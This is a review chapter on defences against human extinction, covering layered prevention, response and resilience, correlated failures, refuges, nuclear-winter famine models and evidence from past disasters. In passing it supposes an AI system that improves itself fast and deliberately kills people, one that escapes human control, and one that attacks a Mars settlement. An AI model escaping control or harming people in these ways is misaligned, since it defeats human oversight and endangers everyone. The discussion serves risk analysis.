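*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the most widely used account of how these measures fit together. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a danger from starting, response stops it from growing, and resilience stops it from reaching everyone. A measure can strengthen more than one layer, but most mainly affect one.

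Prevention can fail for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Some dangers are natural, and nobody controls them. A small group may cause harm without knowing that its activity is dangerous, by accident, or on purpose. A large group may cause harm unknowingly, as people did when they began burning fossil fuels, or because its members know about the harm but fail to coordinate, or because they are fighting a war. Better safety systems help to prevent accidents but do little to stop a terrorist.

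The response to a catastrophe depends on how the damage grows. An asteroid impact is global almost at once, so any response has to be ready beforehand. A nuclear war can grow in a few enormous steps, because a handful of people control a large arsenal. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step could stop it. An epidemic grows in many small steps, which gives people more chances to intervene, and early action is much more effective than late action. An epidemic will do more damage if its symptoms appear late or if it makes countries less willing to cooperate.

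Resilience fails directly when a catastrophe kills everybody. To do that, a danger must be everywhere, travel wherever people go, or involve someone who hunts down the survivors. Submarine crews and isolated peoples might escape a virus, but not an intelligent enemy that knew where they were. Resilience fails indirectly when a catastrophe leaves survivors but causes extinction later, by ruining the environment they need or destroying an ability that humanity needs in the long run.

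Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five examples:

| Danger | How it starts | How it grows | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Many small steps | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid darkens the sky | Nature | Global at once | Crops fail |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war | Accident | A few large steps | Crops fail in a nuclear winter |
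| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict | A few large steps | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| An AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast | Unforeseen harm | A few large steps | The system deliberately kills people |

The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but require different defences. More reliable warning systems and emergency food would help with the war that begins by accident, while diplomacy and preserving the knowledge needed to rebuild would be more useful for the other. Classifying dangers only by their hazard would obscure this difference.

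### The arithmetic of the layers

To cause extinction, a danger has to get through all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability as

p = c × g × e

where *c* is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe in some period, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global. Suppose that *c* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.05. Then

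p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three halves the result, to one in two thousand.

Planners should therefore compare proportional reductions rather than absolute ones, by estimating how many times a given amount of money could halve each probability. In this example, subtracting 0.04 from *g* reduces the risk only from 0.001 to 0.0008, but subtracting 0.04 from *e* reduces it to 0.0002, because *e* was smaller to begin with.

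The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so people with a large budget should spread it over all three. Suppose halving the probability for any layer costs £1 million the first time, £2 million the second and £4 million the third. A government with £9 million could halve one layer's probability three times, with £2 million left over, or halve each of the three twice. The first plan cuts the risk to an eighth of its original level and the second to a sixty-fourth. A donor with only £1 million should choose the layer where it does most good.

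There are exceptions even for large budgets. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so *g* is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food.

The formula is most useful for comparing measures against one danger. It does not show how to divide money between dangers, although one could calculate the product for each and also estimate what the money would achieve. It covers only extinction, not permanent dictatorship.

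### When the layers fail together

Multiplying three small probabilities can give a reassuringly small result, but the result is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. The probability *e*, for instance, must apply to a world in which prevention and response have already failed. Such a world is probably in worse shape than usual, and whatever caused the response to fail may also have weakened the survivors.

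An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is in a bad state 10% of the time, perhaps because the great powers are at war, and that response and resilience are both much weaker then. Suppose also that a catastrophe is equally likely to start in either state.

| | Bad state (10% of the time) | Otherwise (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a catastrophe becomes global (*g*) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
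| Chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.068 |
| Chance that a catastrophe causes extinction | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0418 |

An analyst who estimated the two averages separately and multiplied them would get 0.17 × 0.068 = 0.0116. The true probability is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0418

which is about 3.6 times higher. The formula itself is still correct. The analyst's mistake was to use the average value of *e* over all times. Nearly half of the catastrophes that become global do so in the bad state, so the right value of *e* is about 0.25, not 0.068.

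In this case, about 96% of the risk comes from the bad state. If the world were in that state 5% of the time instead of 10%, the risk would fall by almost half, to 0.0219. A response plan that halved *g* only in ordinary times would lower it only to 0.0409. Preventing a great-power war could therefore be one of the best defences against extinction by pandemic, even if the war itself posed no threat to human survival.

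Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits interactions between layers, but they discuss "risk factors", conditions that weaken several defences at once. Regional wars are one example, because they make global cooperation harder. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might also cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, happened in a similar way on a much smaller scale. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

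Some evidence suggests that the worst disasters weaken several layers at once. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and surveyed specialists about a United Nations list of 302 hazards. They identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, among them pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear winter and wars between states. These hazards tend to overwhelm the services meant to respond to them and erode the trust that countries need to help each other. The evidence is mostly expert judgement, so we cannot tell from it how strongly the layers' failures are correlated, but it makes independent failure a poor default assumption.

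Adding more defences does not make civilisation robust if they share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems do what people intend with seven ways in which such techniques can fail. If all seven techniques failed in the same circumstances, using them together would be no safer than using one. Emergency plans for a power cut have a similar weakness if they are stored only on computers, because the power cut could make them inaccessible.

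Layers can also help each other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a case in which containing an AI system that has escaped human control might require shutting down critical infrastructure. Leaders are more likely to order the shutdown in time if they know society can get through it, so greater resilience would also improve the response.

Resilience might make people careless about prevention. During the Cold War, critics of civil defence feared that governments with good shelters would try to fight and win a nuclear war instead of avoiding one. Baum thinks this effect is probably limited for global catastrophes, because they are too horrible for anyone to accept. He notes, however, that nobody has studied it rigorously.

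Interactions of this kind make progress hard to measure. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a milder catastrophe, which would have a 5% chance of ending humanity, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which would have a 50% chance of doing so. The total risk is 1.4%, and humanity would survive 86% of catastrophes. If the chance of the milder kind is halved, the total risk falls to 1.2%, but humanity would survive only 80% of the catastrophes that remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that survival odds after a catastrophe can worsen even while existential risk falls. A government that judged its defences only by survival odds would think it had made things worse.

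### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have long distinguished a disaster from the event that sets it off. An earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody. It becomes a disaster when people live in the area and their buildings are too weak. Liu and colleagues apply this to the end of humanity:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how the two come into contact. Unlike *c*, *g* and *e*, these are not probabilities that you can multiply to get a meaningful number. The equation is a reminder that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, as when strong buildings save lives in earthquakes that nobody can prevent.

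Liu and colleagues, like Kuhlemann, think that researchers neglect undramatic dangers. They are concerned about "boring apocalypses", in which a civilisation declines slowly through many interacting problems, or a modest shock brings down an already fragile society. A world that depends on a few staple crops, for example, is vulnerable to a new plant disease that a more varied agriculture would survive. Liu and colleagues warn that a convenient technical fix for one hazard could give politicians an excuse to ignore weaknesses like this.

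This approach has little to offer against extreme hazards. If a physics experiment destroyed the space around the Earth, a well-run society would fare no better than a badly run one. Prevention may be the only defence against some dangers. The approach is also less precise than the three-layer model, because almost any social problem can count as a vulnerability, and a government can't fix them all. It does, however, direct attention to the conditions that make several layers fail together. In the invented case above, the bad state is a vulnerability, and reducing it does more good than most measures aimed at the hazard.

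Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as our need for food and air. Some exist because people have failed to act, such as the lack of a complete defence against asteroids. Others exist because people have acted carelessly, for example by building electricity grids that a solar storm could disable.

The hardest vulnerabilities to remove are those that people keep on purpose. Intelligence agencies sometimes leave flaws in critical software unrepaired so that they can exploit them against rivals. Nuclear powers may keep missiles ready to launch on warning, despite the danger of a false alarm, because they think it strengthens deterrence. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed that if there were no chance of nuclear weapons going off, they would not deter anybody. Better engineering can make an accidental launch less likely, but it can't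 eliminate the risk while governments believe they need it.

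## What simulations and reviews show about refuges, food and safe places

If prevention and response fail to stop a disaster, survival depends largely on having food and a safe place to be. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers rely on computer models, evidence from smaller disasters and reviews of each other's work. In *No Place to Hide?*, published in August 2026, Jehn and colleagues compared how well different countries would cope and found none that is resilient to every danger they considered. Australia came out best, but even it would struggle without trade.

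### Comparing countries

The comparison covers three overlapping groups of dangers:

- **Sudden loss of sunlight.** A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact fills the upper atmosphere with soot, sulphates or dust.
- **Loss of infrastructure.** Electricity fails across a continent or more, perhaps because of a solar storm, a cyberattack, or a nuclear weapon exploded so high up that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. A pandemic could do the same if people stopped going to work.
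- **Pandemics**, whether natural or engineered.

The list leaves out AI, which many experts rank as the largest risk and from which distance would probably offer little protection.

Jehn and colleagues screened 3,200 records from a database search down to 75 documents. Specialists on the team added 77 that the search had missed, for a total of 152. The team noted every factor that a document linked to resilience. They also counted how often the documents named each country as resilient or vulnerable, and added countries that seemed to fit the factors.

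Australia has several advantages as a refuge. It lies in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and would cool less after a nuclear war in the north. It produces a lot of food in several climate zones, has forests, coal and gas, and can close its borders. But it needs imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

Many things that protect a country from one danger expose it to another. An isolated country can shut out a virus, but is far from help if its electricity grid fails. A large industrial base could switch to making emergency food, but it also depends on digital systems and long supply chains. Farms that use a lot of fertiliser produce a bigger surplus in normal times, but lose more of it if the fertiliser runs out. Even eating less meat has a drawback, because grain grown for animals is a reserve that people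 could eat in an emergency.

Jehn and colleagues call Tasmania a possible "refuge in a refuge" if the sun dims, because it is a temperate farming island that belongs to Australia. But it is also in one of the zones most exposed to solar storms.

A country's location is fixed, but its government can store food, make the power grid easier to run in separate sections, and reduce corruption and inequality. Jehn and colleagues recommend starting with good government and decentralisation, which appeared to help against all three groups of dangers and conflicted with little else. Much of the evidence is correlational, however, and countries with honest governments also tend to be rich and healthy.

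The ranking of countries is less well supported than the list of trade-offs. A factor counted if a single document mentioned it, whether the support was data, a model or only an argument. The specialists chose half of the documents themselves, without a shared search method. Australia and New Zealand also come up often partly because a small group of researchers has written many of the papers on them. Uruguay has many of the same strengths but has received much less attention. Jehn and colleagues therefore present the countries as illustrations. We can reasonably conclude that a remote, stable country with a food surplus has a better chance than most, but not that Australia would do better than Uruguay.

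### Islands

Islands appear throughout this literature because the sea slows temperature changes and makes borders easier to control. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a partial test. Jehn and colleagues cite a comparison in which islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 in other places, even though islands generally scored worse on epidemic preparedness. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands, but not elsewhere.

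Places that aren't islands can also keep a virus out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which both limited the spread of Covid-19 for long periods with strict controls. While the paper was under review, China began struggling to contain Omicron and Western Australia decided to reopen its borders. A refuge can therefore last long enough for researchers to develop a vaccine, even if it isn't permanent.

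Islands also continued to receive cargo during Covid-19, but a much deadlier pandemic might stop the ships. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need but lack the factories to sustain an industrial society on their own. New Zealand makes some of its own fertiliser but has active volcanoes and a small industrial base. Very low islands such as Tuvalu are poor refuges of any kind because they are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas.

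### Purpose-built refuges

Jebari, who wanted several independent barriers against extinction, proposed much smaller safe places. Each would be underground, far from cities and military bases, and hold about 150 people aged 18 to 40. The residents would grow crops under artificial light, keep fish, and get electricity from a small nuclear reactor. They would have supplies for at least a few decades, frozen embryos to increase genetic variety, and tools and manuals for restarting industry.

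Most importantly, people would live in the refuge all the time. An engineered virus could spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, so people who fled to a shelter when they heard the news might bring it in. Jebari suggests choosing residents by lot, as for jury service, quarantining them for a few weeks and replacing them about once a year. The doors might lock automatically for a while after a warning sign such as a stock market crash, so that nobody rushed out to look for relatives.

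Jebari compares the cost of a refuge to that of a large nuclear submarine, about $2 billion, and argues that even at ten times that price it would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but if 150 randomly chosen citizens went home every year, 1,500 people would know it within a decade. A sealed underground refuge also has to get rid of its own heat, so *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) suggests building near running groundwater or in ice.

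Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubted that refuges would add much. A refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive, and they can help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Beckstead thought the last condition was hard to meet because many people already live or work in something like a refuge. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. A nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from the rest of the world and don't need its technology.

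Beckstead went through the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found only a few in which a refuge might matter:

| Danger | Could a refuge help? |
|---|---|
| Runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines, physics disasters | Very little, because the people inside would die too |
| Earthquakes and hurricanes | No need, because most of humanity would survive anyway |
| Extreme climate change, a nearby supernova | Very little, because the damage would last too long |
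| An engineered pandemic | Possibly, if it reached nearly everyone else |
| Famine after a nuclear war, eruption or impact | Possibly, by keeping some food out of reach of everyone outside |
| Collapse of social order | Possibly, by keeping an organised group together with food, tools and skills |

He also considered cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons designed to leave long-lasting radioactive fallout. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity about every five years, so only people with decades of supplies could wait for it to fade. But there is no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and spreading the fallout evenly enough to kill everybody would be very difficult.

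Jebari's design looks most useful against an engineered pandemic, against which existing refuges all have weaknesses. Bunkers usually stand empty until an alarm, submarines have to return to port, and isolated peoples often have little resistance to outside diseases. Beckstead accepted that people in a refuge might be better placed to rebuild an industrial civilisation than societies that have never wanted one, but he thought it very unlikely that a pandemic would leave them as the only survivors.

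Jebari and Beckstead disagree most about unforeseen dangers, which were Jebari's main reason for building refuges. Beckstead replied that refuges help with few known dangers, so we should expect them to help with few unknown ones. This is a reasonable guess, though the dangers people have thought of may not be representative of those they haven't. Beckstead suspected that money would do more good spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, storing food and skills for reconstruction, or testing ways to produce food quickly in a crisis.

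### How a darkened sky ruins harvests

After a nuclear attack on cities, large fires could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise higher, and winds spread it around the world. The ground gets less light and becomes colder. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops grow slowly, and frost may kill them before they ripen. Volcanic eruptions also cool the Earth, mainly through sulphates that reflect sunlight, but soot can rise higher and make the cold last 10 or 15 years.

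*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) starts from an extreme case in which the United States and Russia explode 4,400 nuclear weapons over cities and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands are on average 16°C colder and get 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain and snow. In the earlier simulation that supplied the paper's crop figures, global crop production fell by 89% and an estimated three-quarters of humanity starved.

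Smaller wars could still cause famines far from the fighting. In the same simulation, 5 million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan cut the calories from major crops by about 7% over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes, the loss reached about 50%.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over how much soot a nuclear war would produce. The United States Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), identifies major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their effects on the climate. Researchers have to estimate how much material would burn, how the fires would behave, how high the smoke would rise and what would happen to it afterwards, and an error in any of these estimates affects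 the ones that follow.

Forest fires provide some evidence about the later stages. Sunlight warmed the smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, and the smoke rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This supports the idea that soot can rise by absorbing sunlight, but those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest simulated war. They also don't provide evidence about how a modern city would burn.

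The National Academies recommended that government agencies support systematic comparisons between models. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, panel members at a public event about the report urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. For now, the 150-million-tonne case is better used as a severe test of emergency plans than as a forecast.

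Volcanic eruptions have cooled the climate before, but their local effects are hard to predict. According to Jehn and colleagues, the cooling depends less on the volume of an eruption than on how much sulphur it releases, its latitude, the season and whether other eruptions occur around the same time. They found little data on how a supereruption would affect different regions.

### Feeding people without normal harvests

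Rivers and colleagues calculated how much food the world could produce in the 150-million-tonne case, month by month for ten years. Most of them work at ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies ways to prevent this kind of famine. They set a minimum of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day and worked out what share of people could receive it in the worst month.

| Measures, each added to those above | Share fed without food trade | Share fed with food trade |
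|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; some animal feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food and meat rationed for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's needs come before those of animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Large-scale production of emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

The last row includes five kinds of emergency food. Farmers in the tropics would switch to crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes and sugar beet. Builders would put up simple greenhouses covering 190 million hectares, roughly the area of Mexico. Coastal countries would farm seaweed. Paper mills would turn plant fibre into sugar, and new factories would feed natural gas to microbes and harvest the protein.

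Emergency foods help much more if countries continue to trade. They feed an extra 17% of people without trade and an extra 40% with it, because a country can't use its surplus to feed its neighbours if exports have stopped. Without imports, many people in Nigeria would starve before the new foods were ready, because the country has small food stocks and a late growing season.

The 109% figure would leave only a small surplus, and it depends on industries growing extremely fast. Seaweed farming would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the production that Rivers and colleagues cite for 2016. They allow seaweed to supply up to 10% of people's calories, so losing it could wipe out the surplus. They estimate that the research and pilot projects needed to prepare the emergency foods before the disaster would cost $30 million to $300 million. That is cheap compared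 with the possible benefit, but it would not pay for the factories, greenhouses and farms.

Trade is probably the weakest assumption. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine, all tiny shocks compared with a nuclear winter. If a few large exporters did the same in a nuclear winter, others might follow. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the trade network and found that a sudden loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries. Agreements made in advance might keep some trade going, but nobody knows whether governments would honour them while their own citizens were hungry.

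### Settlements beyond Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be a backup for humanity only if it could survive without Earth. Until then, any catastrophe that stopped supply flights would eventually kill the settlers too.

Self-sufficiency is a demanding standard. Jebari uses a minimum of 80 colonists, based on estimates of how few people first settled the Americas, but that number is about genetics. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that 100 people could sustain even a farming society and thought they might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Settlers on Mars could not live as hunter-gatherers. They would need to make their own air, food, medicines, electronics and spare parts, and the machines that produce them. Even Australia, which has more than 25 million people, farmland and breathable air, depends on imports.

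Jebari multiplied a published cost estimate for a four-person Moon base by 20. This gave about $700 billion to build a base for 80 people and $150 billion a year to run it, not including the industry it would need to become independent. The estimate dates from 2009, and reusable rockets have since made launches cheaper. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* suggests sharing the cost with scientific, political or commercial missions. Cheaper launches and shared costs would not solve the medical problem. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness, and nobody knows whether children could develop normally in the Moon's gravity or on Mars, where gravity is about a third of Earth's.

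A truly independent settlement on Mars would escape an asteroid impact, a volcanic winter or a nuclear war on Earth. It would also be well protected from most pandemics, since the journey takes eight or nine months and an infection would probably appear on the way. It would be much less safe from the dangers that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe as following people wherever they go or hunting down survivors. A hostile AI could send software by radio and machines by rocket, and a war could spread to the settlement if the settlers took sides. Settlers could also bring the beginnings of a permanent tyranny with them, since whoever controls the air supply has great power over everyone else.

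Refuges on Earth are the more practical choice for the next few decades. They could offer much of the same isolation at far lower cost, and their residents could go outside once the danger had passed.

### Conflict and social breakdown

Rivers and colleagues asked whether the world could in principle produce enough food. They left out deaths from the explosions, damaged infrastructure, continued fighting, riots, hoarding, mass migration and economic collapse. They therefore treat their percentages as upper limits on how many people would survive the famine, especially if trade stopped. Some of the missing effects could reduce hunger, for example if people moved to where the food is, but most would probably make it worse.

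One omission is large even on its own. ALLFED's *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* estimates that losing trade and supplies such as fertiliser, fuel and machinery could reduce staple crop production by up to 40%, even with normal sunlight. A nuclear war could block sunlight and disrupt these supplies at the same time. If cold and darkness cut a country's harvest to 17% of normal, and the lack of supplies reduced what remained by 40%, the harvest would fall to about 10% of normal.

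The percentages also depend on who gets the food. In the worst case, 15% of people receive a full ration and everyone else receives nothing. If people shared the same food equally, each would get about 315 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone would starve. Somebody would have to keep the food from most of the population for years, and the hungry would have good reason to fight for it. Beckstead saw this as one of the few situations in which a secret, well-stocked refuge might save people whom nothing else could. He added that an armed group holding a grain store might do the same.

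Even the worst of these results is far from extinction, since 15 per cent of the world's population is more than a billion people. Discussing social collapse, Beckstead thought it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, which would be over 800,000 people today. Models of food supply give some reason to expect survivors, but they can't show whether those survivors would cooperate, rebuild and regain what humanity had lost.

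## What past disasters show about survival and recovery

Humanity has survived giant eruptions, plagues and famines. That record puts an upper limit on estimates of the risk of extinction from natural causes. It is much less informative about technologies our ancestors never faced, or about whether civilisation would recover from a worldwide collapse.

### A limit on natural extinction risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has already lasted to set an upper limit on the rate of extinction from all natural dangers combined. Nobody can estimate that rate by counting past human extinctions, because there are none, and adding up the risks from known dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes would miss any that nobody has discovered.

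Suppose natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending humanity every year. The probability of lasting *t* years is then about

e^(−μt)

where e is roughly 2.718. Fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. To find the yearly risk that would have given humanity only a one in ten chance of lasting that long, set e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1. This gives

μ = 2.3 / 200,000 = 0.0000115

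or about one in 87,000. Older starting points give lower limits, and so does accepting a one in ten chance instead of insisting on one in a million.

| Starting point | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
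| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the middle column as a likely upper limit on the risk and the last column as a nearly certain one. The likely limit is about one in 870 per century if we count from the Ethiopian fossils. Ord estimated the risk from dangers of every kind over the next hundred years at one in six.

Other species provide a check on these figures. The highest estimate for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years, or about a one in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Human-like species lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The mammal rate and the human-like species' lifespans are both compatible with the limits from our own survival.

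One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years on average. If each had a high chance of killing everyone, humanity would probably not be here. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, was once a popular explanation for a supposed near-extinction of humans. But people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter. Those records average over decades, so they could have missed a short but severe crisis.

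### Whether survivors can trust the record

No one can find evidence in their own past of a disaster that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes history look safer than it was. In their example, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no eruption, and humanity would survive in five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 worlds with survivors, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from that frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

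Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks the fact that anyone survived, which is also evidence. To see why, suppose we extend the example to eleven periods and the survivors find exactly one eruption in their past. We can then compare two possible chances of an eruption in each period.

| | Chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 | Chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 |
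|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row alone favours the more dangerous world by about four to one, the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the more dangerous world hardly ever has survivors after eleven periods. Together, these two facts favour the safer world by about 72 to one, and the survivors can trust the frequency they observe.

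Thomas argues that survivors can treat their own survival as evidence, even though they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so humanity's survival is clearly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about both planets differs from the Martian only in knowing "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason for that to change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. This step remains controversial because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

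Even without Thomas's argument, the bias would probably be small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. When reaching that stage depends on a single chance event, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

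The correction becomes large only if science needs an almost fixed time to appear, close to 200,000 years. Then every scientist would see a long past, no matter how much luck their ancestors had needed to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, because some people in Africa had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

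### Dangers without a long record

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and putting 80 years into the same formula gives

2.3 / 80 = 0.029

or almost 3% a year. A risk that high would probably end humanity within a few decades, yet our survival since 1945 is only weak evidence against it.

A rough calculation shows how easily a human-made extinction risk could exceed the natural one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even his lower estimate implies an extinction risk of one in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the nearly certain limit of one in 14,000 for all natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, but the risk would still exceed the *likely* limit for natural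 causes if either were several times too high.

Modern life can also make natural hazards worse. A country might mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack, and aircraft can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Baum's warning that the survival record leaves out such interactions between natural hazards and the weaknesses of modern civilisation. In their review of possible causes of extinction, they find much firmer evidence about natural causes than about human ones.

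| Danger | Evidence that it could cause extinction |
|---|---|
| Asteroid | An object over 1 km wide has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth this century |
| Supervolcano | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone |
| Natural pandemic | No credible account of how one could do it alone |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely to do it directly, but would leave humanity less able to deal with other threats |
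| Climate change | Some authors think the direct risk very low; others say researchers have neglected the worst cases |
| Engineered pathogen | Estimates range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
| Artificial intelligence | No precedent, and leading researchers disagree sharply |

Considering causes of extinction one at a time may understate the danger. The asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs struck an environment already under stress from enormous lava flows in India. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still think a species as widespread and adaptable as ours would be very hard to wipe out, even with several disasters together.

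### Societies that suffered great losses

A species can survive a disaster that ruins whole societies. According to one estimate in the review, diseases brought by European colonists in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Many peoples survived, but they also faced conquest, and much of what they lost never came back. World population eventually grew far beyond its earlier level, so anyone looking only at the total would see a recovery.

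The 1918 influenza spread around the world but killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. History therefore includes severe regional disasters and less severe global ones, but no example of a society recovering while every other society was in equally serious trouble.

Historians have studied what helped societies cope with regional disasters. The cold period from about 536 to 556 CE is a useful, though much milder, stand-in for a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues report that societies did better during it if many people took part in politics, authority was shared, and information passed between communities as well as down from the rulers. In the Justinianic plague, which began in the same period, recovery was easier where leaders adapted and did not fight among themselves. Studies of large historical datasets also link high inequality to vulnerability.

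These findings are plausible, but cause and effect could run in both directions. People with enough to eat have less reason to fight each other, so a milder disaster may partly explain the absence of infighting. Most communities in the sixth century also grew their own food, which gave local decision-making an advantage it would often lack today.

### Covid-19 as a test

Covid-19 allows a more careful comparison, because it reached almost every country quickly and researchers could measure its effects. By June 2024 it had caused about 27 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. That is roughly one person in 300, about a thirtieth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

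*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined border controls in 193 jurisdictions during 2020 and 2021. It is the source of the island death rates that Jehn and colleagues cite, which were about a third of those elsewhere. Five jurisdictions openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. On average, they had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others had 166.5 more.

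Boyd and colleagues found that islands with longer border closures had fewer deaths, even after adjusting for national income. When they adjusted for government corruption, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Less corrupt governments may have kept borders closed for longer and also run better health services, but only 19 islands had data on corruption, too few to separate these influences reliably.

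In a simple comparison of all countries, however, places that never fully closed their borders had the lowest average death rate. Many of them were rich countries in Western Europe. *Comparing the Covid-19 response and major outcomes in island nations* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) found that among rich islands, those that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus generally did better than those that only tried to slow it down, so being surrounded by sea does not fully explain the islands' results.

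The figures for 2020 and 2021 may overstate the success of countries that only postponed their outbreaks. In New Zealand, however, total deaths since the start of the pandemic stayed below the expected level until April 2023, more than a year after the strictest border controls ended. By the time the virus spread widely there, most people could get a vaccine.

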